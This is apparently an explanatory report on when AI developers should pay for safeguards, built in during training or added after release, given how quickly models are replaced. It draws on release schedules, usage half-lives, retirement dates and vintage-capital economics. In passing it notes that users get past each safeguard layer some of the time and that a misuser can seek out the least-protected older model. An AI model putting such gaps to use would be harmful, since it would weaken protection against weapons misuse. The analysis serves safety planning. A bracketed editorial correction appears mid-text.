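# When to pay for AI safeguards if models are soon replaced: during training or after release

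## What choice is being timed, and what makes an AI model obsolete?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) can build a safeguard into a model during training or add one to the finished model afterwards. Both kinds are meant to prevent malfunction and misuse, such as a request for help with a weapon. The choice is more than an engineering matter because the leading developers replace their best models within months. A company that pays for a safeguard during training may therefore lose it when the model is replaced. If the company waits, the safeguard may not be ready until customers have done most of their work with the model.

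Suppose a developer is about to start training a model. Its safety team wants to remove hazardous biology from the training data, which takes staff and time now. Someone else proposes releasing the model first and putting a filter around it later. The better choice depends partly on how long the model will last. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 has the date August 5, 2025 in its identifier, and according to the company's *Model deprecations*, Anthropic stopped serving it on August 5, 2026. Newer models overtake an old one much sooner than that. Anthropic's earliest retirement dates for Opus 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5 are six to ten weeks apart, which suggests that the models were released at about the same intervals. So the developer should expect its model to lead for weeks and stay in service for about a year.

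### The stages of a model's life

A model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights. It processes text or images by passing signals through a network of connected nodes, and each weight sets the strength of one connection. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of research on advanced AI, describes how developers do this.

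Developers first collect and clean the training data. In pretraining, they run billions or trillions of examples through the network for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, to produce a base model with broad general knowledge. In post-training, they shape the model's behaviour by training it further on chosen examples, rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. They alternate this with tests until the results meet their specifications. Post-training takes less computing power than pretraining but a great deal of human labour.

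A developer can then use the model internally, and outsiders rarely learn much about this phase. Release opens the model to others, usually through a chat product or a programming interface. Some developers instead publish an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, so the developer cannot withdraw it. After release, developers keep correcting problems, often through further training, without repeating the pretraining. A provider retires a model when it stops serving it, and Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before doing so. Anthropic also defines an earlier "legacy" status, in which customers can still use a model but the company no longer updates it.

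Going back to an earlier stage of development is expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. A developer that regrets its choice of training data a month after release is very unlikely to start over to add one safeguard. It will wait for the next model generation, meaning the next released model and the training run that produces it.

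### Built-in and added safeguards

A built-in safeguard is a protection that the developer puts into the model's weights before release, either by choosing the training data or through training itself. One example is data curation, in which the developer removes harmful material so that the model never acquires a dangerous capability. Another is adversarial training, in which the developer trains the model on hostile requests, including disguised ones, until it refuses them.

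An added safeguard is a protection that the developer puts around the model after training, or a change that the developer makes to the weights after release. Content filters and user monitors leave the weights unchanged. A content filter checks requests and answers and blocks the harmful ones. A user monitor looks for signs of malicious use across a customer's conversations, so that the company can close the account.

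Weight changes after release are hard to classify because developers can use the same technique before release. For example, "unlearning" is training that suppresses particular knowledge, such as knowledge of biological hazards. If a developer applies it in May and releases the model in June, the safeguard is built in. If the developer waits until September to apply it to the same model, it is an added safeguard with a three-month delay, measured from release to when the safeguard starts to work. Release is the dividing line because users are exposed from then on.

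A company can have an added safeguard, such as a filter, running on release day, with a delay of zero. Data curation, however, has to happen before pretraining or wait for another model.

The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) instead sorts safeguards into those for model training, those for product deployment, and tools for monitoring after deployment, such as watermarks that help trace AI-generated content. This is a sensible way to group techniques, but it is less useful for deciding when to spend. A filter and a later weight update are different kinds of technique, yet both let the developer postpone the expense.

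Companies use both kinds of safeguard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends layering them for some risks, for example by adding input and output filters to a safety-trained model, because users still get past each layer some of the time. Companies then have to decide whether the next million dollars would do more good in the training run or in the system around the finished model. Open-weight models are the exception, because a developer cannot force a filter onto copies that run on other people's computers and so must put nearly all its safeguards in place before release.

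### Why a model loses value without wearing out

An AI model becomes obsolete when it loses its value or its users because something better exists. Unlike a lorry, which loses value partly because its engine wears, a model doesn't wear out. Its weights are numbers in a file, and a copy performs the same after a billion requests as after the first.

Anthropic's conduct shows the difference fairly clearly. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the company committed to keeping the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It still retires models, because the cost and complexity of serving them grow roughly in proportion to the number offered, and retirement frees capacity for newer ones. Retirement is also reversible. Anthropic has formally retired Claude Opus 3, released in March 2024, but still offers it to paying subscribers.

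Outside the companies, Böhlen and Krishna (2026) used Llama 4 Maverick, an older Meta model, to interpret satellite images of mining sites. *Scrapyard AI*, their paper on the project, describes such superseded models as economically discarded rather than broken. The project is media art, not a systematic test, but it shows people putting a model to use after the market has moved on to newer ones.

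*Evolving the Productivity Equation* (Farach, Cambon and Spataro, 2025) describes two ways an AI system loses value: better methods arrive, and its information goes out of date. The paper compares the second to mechanical wear, but the comparison is loose, because a model trained before a change in tax law still gives the same answers after it. The paper also mentions models that deteriorate when retrained on their own outputs, but a model whose weights stay fixed loses value only because of changes outside it.

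Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, turn this into a formal theory. In their model, customers choose among suppliers by capability and price. If all prices are equal, firm *i*'s share of the market is

*s*ᵢ = *K*ᵢ^θ / Σ *K*ₖ^θ,

where *K* is each firm's capability, the sum runs over all firms, and θ measures how strongly customers respond to differences in capability. Take two firms with equal capability, so that each has half the market, and set θ at 2. If one doubles its capability, the other's share drops from 50 to 20 percent, although nothing about its own model has changed.

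The market leader's model also loses value once the firm stops improving it. Zhang and Zhang derive the rate of loss as a fixed amount for upkeep, plus the growth rate of the technological frontier multiplied by 1 + θ(1 − 1/*N*), where *N* is the number of firms. With four firms and θ again at 2, the multiplier is 2.5. If the frontier advanced by 10 percent a year, the leader's model would lose about 25 percent of its value a year, before upkeep.

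These numbers only illustrate the mechanism. Zhang and Zhang assume that a model's value depends on its rivals and work out the consequences, but they don't prove the assumption. Real customers also switch to newer models less readily than the formula suggests. Anthropic acknowledges that some users find a particular model especially useful or compelling even when newer ones are more capable.

A model can lose market value without becoming less capable of harm. An old model that could help someone make a weapon last year can give the same help today. That person may find the old model less attractive once a better one is released, but only if the better one is as easy to misuse. So a model may still need safeguards after it stops earning revenue.

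### Vintages, airbags and software updates

Economists have long studied equipment that improves with each new version. They call all the capital made at one date a vintage, and it carries the technology of that date. Each generation of AI models is a vintage. *Do Major Technology Advancements Lead to Overinvestment?* (Li, 2026) traces the central idea to Robert Solow, who proposed in 1959 that new technology raises productivity only when somebody invests in new capital that contains it. This is called embodied progress, while disembodied progress also improves equipment already in use.

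Some car safety features are fixed when the car is built, and others can be updated after it is sold. A manufacturer that designs a better airbag puts it into next year's cars. People who drive older cars don't benefit until they replace them, so the safety of cars on the road improves only as fast as owners scrap the old ones. If the manufacturer sends out better braking software as an update, cars from several model years can have it within days.

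A built-in safeguard is like the airbag, since users get it only by moving to a new model. A filter is more like the software update, because the developer can put it around models it released a year ago. Unlike a carmaker, a company that runs a model on its own servers can retire it and so push every remaining customer towards a newer one.

Many cases fall in between. Unlike Solow, Li assumes that older capital also becomes more productive as more new capital comes into use. Something similar would happen if a developer produced a filter while working on a new model and then also put it around its older models. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper on how firms adopt AI, uses ρ (rho) for the part of later progress that an already installed system captures. It is low when an upgrade requires a lot of re-engineering and higher when the system is modular. Safeguards probably differ in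 the same way. A filter that reads only the text of requests and answers should move from one model to the next fairly easily, but a monitor that reads a model's internal computations has to fit that model's weights.

### Two effects that pull in opposite directions

When a model is soon replaced, the fixed cost of a safeguard is spread over less use, which is a reason to hesitate before paying for one in every training run. But any given delay in adding the safeguard also leaves a larger share of the model's use unprotected, which is a reason not to wait.

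A shorter model life raises a safeguard's cost per month of use and the share of use that a delay leaves unprotected. Suppose, hypothetically, that a safeguard costs $12 million to develop and that people use the model evenly throughout its life. The safeguard costs $500,000 per month if the model lasts 24 months and $2 million per month if it lasts six. If the developer adds the safeguard three months after release, it misses one eighth of the model's use over 24 months, or half over six. It would miss more if people used the model most heavily just after release.

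The second effect seems to favour building safeguards in during training. The first may favour adding them after release, but that conclusion needs more care.

[Correction to the sentence just above, which came out garbled. It should read: "The second half of that is sound, but the first half needs care."]

An added safeguard also has a development cost, and if it works for only one model, the developer has even less use to spread that cost over. In the six-month case, a $12 million filter that arrives after three months costs $4 million for each month it protects. A short model life matters less when a safeguard has high carry-over, the share of its development cost that the developer need not pay again for the next generation. A data-cleaning method that works for five successive models may be a better buy than a filter that the developer must rebuild each time.

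### How far researchers have studied the question

No published study seems to have applied vintage-capital theory to AI safeguards, though several come close. Rice (2026), in *The macroeconomics of AI capacity*, models the fast obsolescence of specialised AI hardware, but not of the safeguards on the models that run on it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) examines how much providers invest in safety when their business customers bear costs from unsafe models, and finds that competition among those customers generally raises the investment. It does not consider catastrophic risks. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) includes depreciation in a model of AI risk, but all AI capacity expires after a single period, so the lifetime can't vary. The paper suggests gradual depreciation as an extension.

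The closest work on timing is *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), which asks when a laboratory should do safety research if a regulator limits both the monthly risk of catastrophe and the delay to new capabilities. One policy in the paper is to spend a period on safety research alone and then resume development at its former pace. In the version where all danger comes from operating the current model, this policy needs safety research to be only about 3 percent more productive than the theoretical minimum, provided that early knowledge keeps its full value for later models. If half the knowledge loses its value as capability rises, the figure is 80 percent. Gan cautions that the minimum is a loose lower bound in that case, so 80 percent is an upper limit on the policy's shortfall. The scenario also relies on a forecasting group's judgments about risk,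 since nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), favours early spending under its baseline assumptions, because knowledge gained early protects more of what follows. Both papers treat safety as a stock of knowledge that passes from model to model. In Gan's baseline, all of that knowledge carries over. A safeguard in one model's weights may carry over much less, and the 3 and 80 percent figures suggest how much carry-over could matter.

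## How long do AI models stay in use?

A developer can measure a model's life in at least four ways: the time until the developer's next release, the time until someone else's model scores higher, the time until use of the model falls by half (its usage half-life), and the time until the model is retired. For recent leading models, these measures range from less than a month to more than a year, so the choice of measure can determine whether a safeguard looks worth paying for. The usage half-life is the most relevant, since a safeguard only has an effect while people are using the model, but it is also the hardest to observe from outside.

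### Time between releases

In the business magazine Fast Company, Sullivan (2026) counted eight flagship models from Anthropic and six from OpenAI between January and late September 2026. Anthropic released one every 46 days in the first half of the year and one every 26 days in the second. OpenAI slowed slightly, from one every 46 days to one every 51. The gaps between wholly new flagships changed little at either company, because many releases were cheaper or more specialised versions of an existing model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Luna, for example, offer the advances of its flagship GPT-6 Astra for everyday work at a lower price.

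Anthropic's Opus releases did not speed up from 4.6 to 5.5. The gaps between them were 70, 42, 57 and 60 days, calculated from Anthropic's earliest retirement dates for the models. For Opus 4.8, 5 and 5.5, those dates fall exactly one year after the release dates in *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Much of the extra release activity came from Fable, a more expensive line, which had new versions on June 9, September 1 and November 9.

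Releases look more frequent when counted across the whole industry. 新智元 reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together released a major model every 73 days in 2023 and every 18 days in 2026. Adding ten Chinese developers brings the 2026 figure to about one flagship every six days. *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), an article in the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala, counts 44 models, including lightweight ones, from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in 2026 up to November 18, with 12 of them in the last six weeks.

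These numbers are little help in estimating how long any one model stays in use. If two companies each release a model every 40 days, a new model appears every 20 days on average, although neither company has sped up. A developer planning its safeguards should look mainly at its own release schedule and separate new training runs from repackaged models. Otherwise it will overestimate how often it has to start again.

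Release dates also depend on more than technical progress. An analyst at the research firm Gartner told Sullivan that AI companies time releases to protect market share, win business customers or shape investors' expectations. Another analyst, at the financial data firm PitchBook, raised the possibility that faster releases simply shorten each model's life while the costs of computing and safety stay high. If so, a developer that has to pay for a safeguard again with every model would get less use from each payment.

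### Time at the top

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many test results into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for about a year, until early 2024. The top model has since changed 17 times, with a median lead of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the longest lead since GPT-4, at just over three months. In *The AI Colander*, the venture investor Tunguz (2026) gives a similar figure, an average of 41 days.

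When a model loses the lead, a customer whose application already works has little reason to react, because the gap tends to be small. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or about two points every seven weeks. In March 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook o1 by about two points, 144.6 to 142.7. OpenAI's o3 overtook Gemini 16 days later with 147.1. Epoch's 90 percent confidence intervals overlap in both cases, so some of the 17 changes in the lead may lie within measurement error.

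Most traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, goes to models that are not state of the art. According to *Model Release Exhaustion* (Tunguz, 2026), these models process 84 percent of the service's tokens, the short pieces of text in which it measures traffic. The six models that handle most of that 84 percent deliver about 77 percent of the leading performance at 2.5 percent of the price of Claude Fable 5. A model can therefore be heavily used without ever leading, so the seven-week figure is a poor substitute for data on use.

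### How fast use falls

The most direct data come from Vercel, a cloud company whose AI Gateway routes requests from customers' applications to models from many providers. Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines, selon Vercel* reports that the gateway handles more than 100 trillion tokens a month. In a November 2026 report, Vercel put the half-life of AI models at about six weeks.

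A typical model reaches peak use within four weeks of launch, according to TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (2026). Clubic reports that three in four of the teams using a model move to another within a month of that peak. Four in five teams moved to a newer model, and six in ten changed supplier. More than half of requests to language models now go to models less than two months old, up from fewer than three in ten.

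This happened to Claude Fable 5 less than three months after its release. TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* reports that Fable 5's share of spending on the gateway fell from 13.2 percent in July 2026 to 4.9 percent in August. Nine in ten of the teams using it cut back, and more of them switched to Opus 5 than to any other model. Opus 5 was a new model, also from Anthropic, that cost about half as much per token.

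Neither Clubic nor TechRadar gives a formula for the six-week figure, and it isn't clear whether the six weeks start at launch or at the peak. If they start at the peak, a model that peaks in its fourth week falls to half its peak level about ten weeks after launch. The other numbers fit a start at launch better. If three quarters of teams leave within a month of the peak at a steady rate, half of them leave within about 15 days, and four weeks plus 15 days is roughly six weeks.

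That calculation assumes that a team stops using its old model entirely when it switches to a new one, but many teams probably don't. The first edition of Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* found that high-volume customers use more than 30 models on average, so a team could easily move its main work to a new model and keep the old one for a smaller job.

How long a model stays in use also depends on whether "use" means its share of traffic or the amount of work it does. The July edition of Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) shows total token volume growing by 29 percent in a single month. If the total keeps growing at that rate, a model whose share halves in six weeks will still handle about 71 percent of its earlier volume. Volume is the better measure for judging harm, because a smaller share of a bigger market can still include many dangerous requests.

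Part of the jump in requests to very new models may also come from the arrival of a new kind of product, with customers of ordinary models switching about as fast as before. In September 2026, TypeSafe AI launched Jev, a model that picks from a fixed set of answers and writes no text. Clubic reports that such "decision models" now receive almost a third of requests on the gateway. Suppose that all of them are less than two months old and that Vercel counts them as language models. If new models receive half of all requests and decision models receive a third, then other new models get only about a quarter of the remaining requests, which is no higher than the earlier level.

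An earlier edition, Vercel's September report, suggests somewhat slower turnover. TechRadar's *AI models are becoming outdated at record speed* (2026) reports that most tokens in that edition went to models available for less than four months. This figure counts tokens while the later one counts requests, so the two don't establish a trend by themselves.

Vercel's customers may also not be typical. As Clubic points out, they use a product whose main attraction is easy switching between models, and Vercel benefits if other companies decide they need that flexibility. Cadena 3's *Jev se convierte en el modelo de IA más adoptado de Vercel* (2026) adds that the gateway's data may understate use of large suppliers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Six weeks is probably near the fast end of the range for business customers.

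### The customers who stay

Vercel's own data also show that some old models are still widely used. In October 2026, 20 percent of teams used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, year-old model, according to TechRadar. Its successor, Haiku 5.5, was at 22 percent, and the new Opus 5.5 was at 18 percent. Sonnet 5.5 led with 26 percent. The shares overlap because teams use several models. They also don't reflect how much each team uses a model, and TechRadar notes that teams generally use the older models less. Still, a steady six-week half-life would leave a model with about 0.25 percent of its original use after a year, which is hard to reconcile with a fifth of teams still using Haiku 4.5.

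Investors have found similar holdouts by tracking users grouped by the month they started. *The Cinderella Glass Slipper Effect*, by the venture capital firm a16z, reports that Claude 4 Sonnet kept roughly 40 percent of its May 2025 launch users four months later. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro kept about as many of its early users, but people who first tried it in September or October left much faster. a16z explains that early users had found a task the model suited particularly well, while later ones were still comparing models.

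The 40 percent figure describes successful models with unusually loyal users. Tunguz puts the usual retention range between high single digits and about 40 percent, compared with roughly 90 percent for business software over the first five months. Most AI models lose customers faster than ordinary software does, but the better ones keep a substantial minority well past six weeks.

Customers may have good practical reasons to keep using older models. *State of AI Engineering*, a report from the monitoring software company Datadog, notes that changing a model can alter speed, cost and failure rates without any obvious change in the customer's code. A company with a working system therefore has to test the replacement, and for a small internal tool that may not be worth a week of an engineer's time. Price could explain much of the remaining use of older models, since a lot of OpenRouter's traffic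 goes to cheap models.

### The long record from science

Vercel's reports cover only months. The best evidence for changes over several years comes from scientific papers. In *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, Trišović (2026) studied 62 large language models (LLMs), AI models that process and write text, dating from 2019 to 2023.

Trišović collected 108,514 papers that cite these models. Most only mention them, so Trišović used another AI model to classify, from the sentences around each citation, whether the researchers had used the cited model to produce their results, for example to classify documents. Help with writing didn't count. This left 22,504 papers, which Trišović weighted to represent papers whose full text was unavailable. When checked against human labels, the classifier wrongly marked 6 percent of background sentences as use and found 57.6 percent of the sentences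 that described use. The missed sentences lower the totals, but they should not much change the shape of the rise and fall in a model's use if they are spread evenly over time.

The study defines two measures. Let *u*(τ) be the number of papers using a model at age τ. Time to peak is the age τ* at which *u* is highest. Lifespan is the length of the unbroken period around the peak during which use stays at or above half its maximum:

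ℓ = τ⁺ − τ⁻, where *u*(τ) ≥ ½ *u*(τ*) for every age τ from τ⁻ to τ⁺.

Suppose the number of papers using a model passes 500 a year at age one, peaks at 1,000 at age two and drops below 500 at age four. Its time to peak is two years, and its lifespan, the time it spends above half its peak, is three years. This lifespan includes part of the rise to the peak, so it isn't the same as a half-life. Because each model is compared with its own peak, a specialist model counts as much as a famous one.

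Trišović fitted a parabola to each model's yearly counts. The estimates include only the 57 models whose curve rose and then fell. The study excluded models whose use was still rising at the end of 2025, since their peak was still unknown, and models whose fitted curve had no peak.

To measure the change over time, Trišović fitted

log(φ) = α₀ + α₁ × release year,

where φ is either time to peak or lifespan. For time to peak, α₁ came out at −0.318, and 1 − *e*^(−0.318) is about 27 percent. Each later year of release therefore went with a 27 percent shorter time to peak. The corresponding figure for lifespan was 23 percent. Models from 2019 peaked after 4.0 years on average, those from 2021 after 2.9 and those from 2023 after 1.5.

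Release year predicted both measures better than a model's size, design or openness did. Trišović thinks competition probably explains this, because a model loses its users when better alternatives arrive, whatever its own qualities. The data are consistent with this explanation but can't confirm it.

The direction of the trend seems reliable. It holds when the threshold for lifespan changes and when each family of models, such as GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4, is treated as one. The exact rate is less certain, because models from 2023 have only three yearly counts and a parabola can fit any three points exactly. When Trišović kept only models with at least three years of observation, the yearly fall in time to peak shrank from 27 to 23.5 percent. With at least four years, it was 17.9 percent, which is still fast but a third lower than the headline figure.

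Leaving out models that were still rising could also bias the result, because it removes models that start slowly and may last longest. If the excluded models were mostly recent, lifespans would seem to be shortening more than they are. Only three models were excluded for this reason, so the bias is probably small, though Trišović advises reading the lifespans as lower bounds.

Citations also miss a good deal of use, because researchers may use a model informally or stop citing one that has become a standard part of their software. Trišović argues that this hides more use of old, established models, so the measured shortening understates the real one. The underlying databases favour English-language and open-access papers. Papers also appear months after the research is done, so a model can seem to be in use after researchers have stopped using it.

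For a commercial developer, the larger problem is that nearly all the models sampled had open weights (53 of 55 in one breakdown). Researchers could run these models for as long as they liked, so they stopped using them by choice, without a provider forcing them to switch. The decline in use is therefore good evidence that models lose users while they still work, but weaker evidence about paid services. In *Wasted large language models*, Husom, Nylund and Prillard (2026) call for the same kind of research on industry and consumers.

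Extending the trend to current models would be risky. If the time to peak use kept shortening by 27 percent a year, it would fall from 1.5 years for 2023 models to about seven months for 2026 models. Vercel's customers reach the peak in four weeks. The gap may simply be because changing a setting in an application takes less time than finishing a scientific study.

### Retirement

Retirement dates are the most reliable evidence, because providers publish them. The table uses dates from OpenAI's *Deprecations* and from Anthropic. The OpenAI dates marked "announced" are from its schedule as of August 2026.

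| Model | Date of version | Retirement date | Time in service | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | March 14, 2023 | March 26, 2026 | 36 months | Retired |
| GPT-4, second version | June 13, 2023 | October 23, 2026 | 40 months | Announced |
| o3 | April 16, 2025 | December 11, 2026 | 20 months | Announced |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | December 11, 2026 | 16 months | Announced |
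| Claude Opus 3 | February 29, 2024 | January 5, 2026 | 22 months | Retired |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 14, 2025 | June 15, 2026 | 13 months | Retired |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2025 | August 5, 2026 | 12 months | Retired |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | November 30, 2026 | 14 months | Retired |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 1, 2025 | January 22, 2027 | 15 months | Announced |

The lifetimes in the table may be slightly too long because they start from the date in each model's identifier, which can be a few weeks before customers get access. For example, Haiku 4.5's identifier is dated October 1, 2025, but its earliest retirement date of October 15, 2026 suggests it was released on October 15, 2025.

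AI models' service lives have shortened since GPT-4 and Opus 3, but those of Anthropic's newer models have settled at 12 to 15 months, even as the company releases models more often. So far, the more frequent releases have meant more models in service at once. Anthropic has also promised not to retire Opus 5.5 before September 22, 2027, a year after its release.

Haiku 4.5 will last longer than that. The earliest date Anthropic might have retired it passed in October 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as active after retiring Sonnet 4.5 at the end of November. Anthropic gives 60 days' notice before retiring a model, so Haiku 4.5 should remain available into 2027. This fits its continued popularity on Vercel's gateway.

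Notice periods set a minimum on how long a model stays available after its developer announces its retirement. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models, three months for specialised variants, and as little as two weeks for previews, but reserves the right to retire models sooner for safety or legal reasons. Anthropic gave about six months' notice for Claude 2 and Opus 3 in 2025, but only 60 to 62 days for the Opus models and Sonnet 4.5 in 2026.

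Developers can withdraw preview models much sooner. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 as a preview in February 2025, announced its shutdown that April and removed it from its API in July.

Some use of a model can continue even after a firm retirement date. Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Anthropic's service set their own retirement schedules for Anthropic's models. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown. Copies of open-weight models can stay in use past any date the developer chooses.

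### What remains after the rush

Most customers have usually stopped using a model by the time its provider retires it. When OpenAI announced several retirements in September 2025, it said use of the models was declining. Its six-month notice period alone is longer than four of Vercel's half-lives, so use would fall by about 95 percent in that time if every customer behaved like the average one on the gateway.

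Not all customers behave that way, however, and a small group that stays can account for much of a model's total use. Suppose 90 percent of a model's initial use declines with a six-week half-life, while the other 10 percent stays constant until the model is retired after 56 weeks. Weekly use falls to 30 percent of its initial level after three months and about 14 percent after six, but the customers who stay account for about 42 percent of the model's lifetime use. If only 2 percent of the initial use persists, their share is about 12 percent.

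So a model can lose most of its use within a few months and still have a large part of its lifetime use ahead. None of the public figures measures how large that part is, because Vercel's 20 percent for Haiku 4.5 counts teams and a16z's 40 percent counts users, rather than the amount of work. A provider can measure it from its own traffic records, and would need to do so before assuming that a year-old model's use is nearly over.

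## How fast does a new safeguard spread as old models are replaced?

A new built-in safeguard spreads only as customers switch models or the developer retires the old ones. Economists studied a similar process in the 1950s and 1960s to learn how quickly better machines raise the output of a whole economy. Their theory gives a simple estimate of how much use stays unprotected, but some of its conclusions about output don't apply to harm.

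### Machines with fixed designs

In 1959 the Norwegian economist Leif Johansen published a model in which technical progress comes only with new equipment. *From Macro Growth to Disaggregated Production Studies* (Førsund and Vislie, 2011) explains that a firm in this model can choose almost any combination of capital and labour before it installs a machine. Once installed, the machine needs the same number of workers for the rest of its life. Edmund Phelps later called this "putty-clay", because the design is soft until the firm commits to it and hard afterwards.

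Data curation is one safeguard that a developer can't redo after pretraining, though the developer can still change the model's weights through further training.

Total output in Johansen's model is the sum of what all surviving machines produce. He considered three cases: machines last forever, a constant fraction disappears each year, or every machine stops at the same age. An AI model on its developer's servers combines the last two, because customers leave gradually and then the developer retires it on a fixed date.

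If machines last forever, Johansen's economy reaches the same long-run growth rate as an economy where firms can reshape their capital at any time, but it takes longer to get there. If a constant fraction of machines is lost each year, a higher loss rate can even raise long-run output when technical progress is fast enough, because better machines replace the lost ones. Replacing AI models quickly could improve safety in the same way, provided each new model is safer than the last.

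Robert Solow's version, published in 1960, weights each vintage by its quality. The effective capital stock at time *t* is

*K*(*t*) = ∫ *q*(*v*) *I*(*v*) *e*^(−δ(*t* − *v*)) d*v*,

where the integral adds up all vintages *v* installed until *t*. *I*(*v*) is the number of machines in a vintage, *q*(*v*) is their quality, and δ is the rate at which machines wear out. Suppose 90 machines of quality 1 survive from last year and a firm adds 50 new ones of quality 1.2. The firm has 140 machines but the equivalent of 150 old ones.

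*The importance of the embodied question revisited* (Boucekkine, del Río and Licandro, 1999) derives this sum from a model in which workers can move between old and new machines. Employers assign workers to each vintage of machine in proportion to its quality-weighted size, so a single number can represent the whole stock.

Averaging the protection of all models in use works as a measure of safety from accidental harm, which can come from whichever model a person happens to be using. But someone who wants help with a weapon can look for the least protected model, so the average doesn't work for deliberate misuse. Even if 95 percent of use has moved to safer models, that person can still use the less protected models that account for the other 5 percent.

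### When owners scrap old machines

*Neoclassical Growth with Fixed Factor Proportions* (Solow, Tobin and colleagues, 1971; first published in 1966) combines new technology with machines that each have a fixed capacity and need a fixed amount of labour. The newest type is at least as good as any older type that costs the same, so firms buy only the newest. More investment therefore mainly modernises the machines in use.

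In models of this kind, an owner keeps a machine until its revenue no longer covers its running cost. The purchase price doesn't matter at that point because the owner has already paid it. Say that wages are the only running cost and take a share *m* of the revenue from a new machine. If wages grow at rate λ while the machine's revenue stays the same, the owner scraps it at age

*T* = ln(1/*m*) / λ.

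With *m* at 60 percent and wages growing by 3 percent a year, the machine lasts about 17 years. If better new machines push wage growth up to 6 percent, it lasts only 8.5 years, although it works as well as ever.

A hosted model's revenue falls as customers leave, but part of the cost of keeping it available stays fixed. Suppose revenue minus usage-based costs starts at 16 times this fixed cost and halves every six weeks. After 24 weeks it will equal the fixed cost, and the provider should retire the model. If a monitoring system doubles the fixed cost, that point comes after 18 weeks. An expensive added safeguard can therefore shorten an old model's life as well as protect its users, whereas a safeguard in the weights usually costs little to keep running.

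Real providers keep their models much longer than 24 weeks. If revenue halves every six weeks, keeping a model in service for a year would make sense only if its initial revenue were about 400 times the fixed cost. Loyal customers and promises of minimum service probably explain more of the 12 to 15 months that Anthropic's recent models last than the scrapping rule does. The rule is still useful for predicting whether a change in costs will make retirement earlier or later.

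### How long unprotected use lasts

Suppose a developer releases a model with a new built-in safeguard at time zero, when all existing use is on unprotected models. Use of the old models then falls at a steady rate *s*, so after time *t* it stands at *e*^(−*st*) of its starting level. Total use grows at rate *g*, to *e*^(*gt*) times its starting level. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives the share of use that is still unprotected:

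*e*^(−*st*) / *e*^(*gt*) = *e*^(−(*g* + *s*)*t*).

Vercel reports a six-week half-life, so *s* is ln 2 divided by 6, or about 0.116 a week. Without growth, a built-in safeguard takes about 26 weeks to reach 95 percent of use, even in this fast-moving market. The 26 weeks start when the protected model comes out. The developer may have had the method ready well before that, but too late for the previous training run.

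Growth in traffic makes the share fall faster. Vercel's traffic grew by 29 percent in one month of 2026, a rate that doubles traffic about every 12 weeks. The table shows what would happen if that rate continued.

| Weeks after release of the protected model | Use of old models, as a percentage of its starting level | Old models' share of all use if the total doubles every 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|
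| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 50 | 35 |
| 12 | 25 | 12.5 |
| 18 | 12.5 | 4.4 |
| 26 | 5 | 1.1 |

With growth, the old models' share falls below 5 percent by week 18 instead of week 26, because new customers use the protected model. But the old models still handle as many requests in week 18 as they would have without growth, so their customers are no safer. If a fixed fraction of those requests leads to harm, the amount of harm is proportional to *e*^(−*st*), which doesn't depend on *g*.

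In an extreme case, no customers leave the old models, but total traffic still doubles every 12 weeks. The old models' share of traffic would fall to 5 percent within a year, while the harm they cause would stay the same. A developer that reports only the percentage of traffic on protected models could therefore show steady progress without reducing that harm at all.

Adding up *e*^(−*st*) over all future time gives the total unprotected use, 1/*s*. For a six-week half-life, this is about 8.7 weeks of use at the starting level. If the half-life doubles, so does this total.

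If Vercel's six weeks is the time it takes a model's share of traffic to halve, and total traffic doubles every 12 weeks, then the number of requests to old models would halve only every 12 weeks. It would take a year instead of half a year to fall by 95 percent.

The formula also assumes that all customers leave the old models at the same rate and that everyone who leaves moves to a protected model. In practice, some switch to another company's model, which may lack the safeguard, and others stay on the old models. If a tenth of customers never move, unprotected use can't fall below 10 percent of its starting level until the provider retires the old models.

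### The same growth rate in the long run

*The New View of Investment* (Phelps, 1962) covers both embodied progress, which comes only with new machines, and disembodied progress, which also improves old ones. According to Boucekkine and colleagues' summary, long-run growth depends only on the sum of the two rates. If total progress is 2 percent a year, long-run growth is the same whether all of it is embodied or all of it is disembodied. But the economy reaches its long-run growth path sooner when a larger part of the progress is embodied.

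Phelps's result concerns how quickly the economy adjusts, for example after a rise in investment. When new machines are much better than old ones, they soon make up most of Solow's quality-weighted sum. An invention that requires new machines still takes longer to reach everyone than one that improves every machine at once.

The same reasoning applies to a safeguard that improves steadily. Suppose the newest model's rate of harmful answers halves every year, use of each older model halves every six weeks, and total use stays constant. The average rate across all use would eventually halve every year too, but it would be about 13 percent higher than if every improvement reached all models immediately, because some people are always using older ones.

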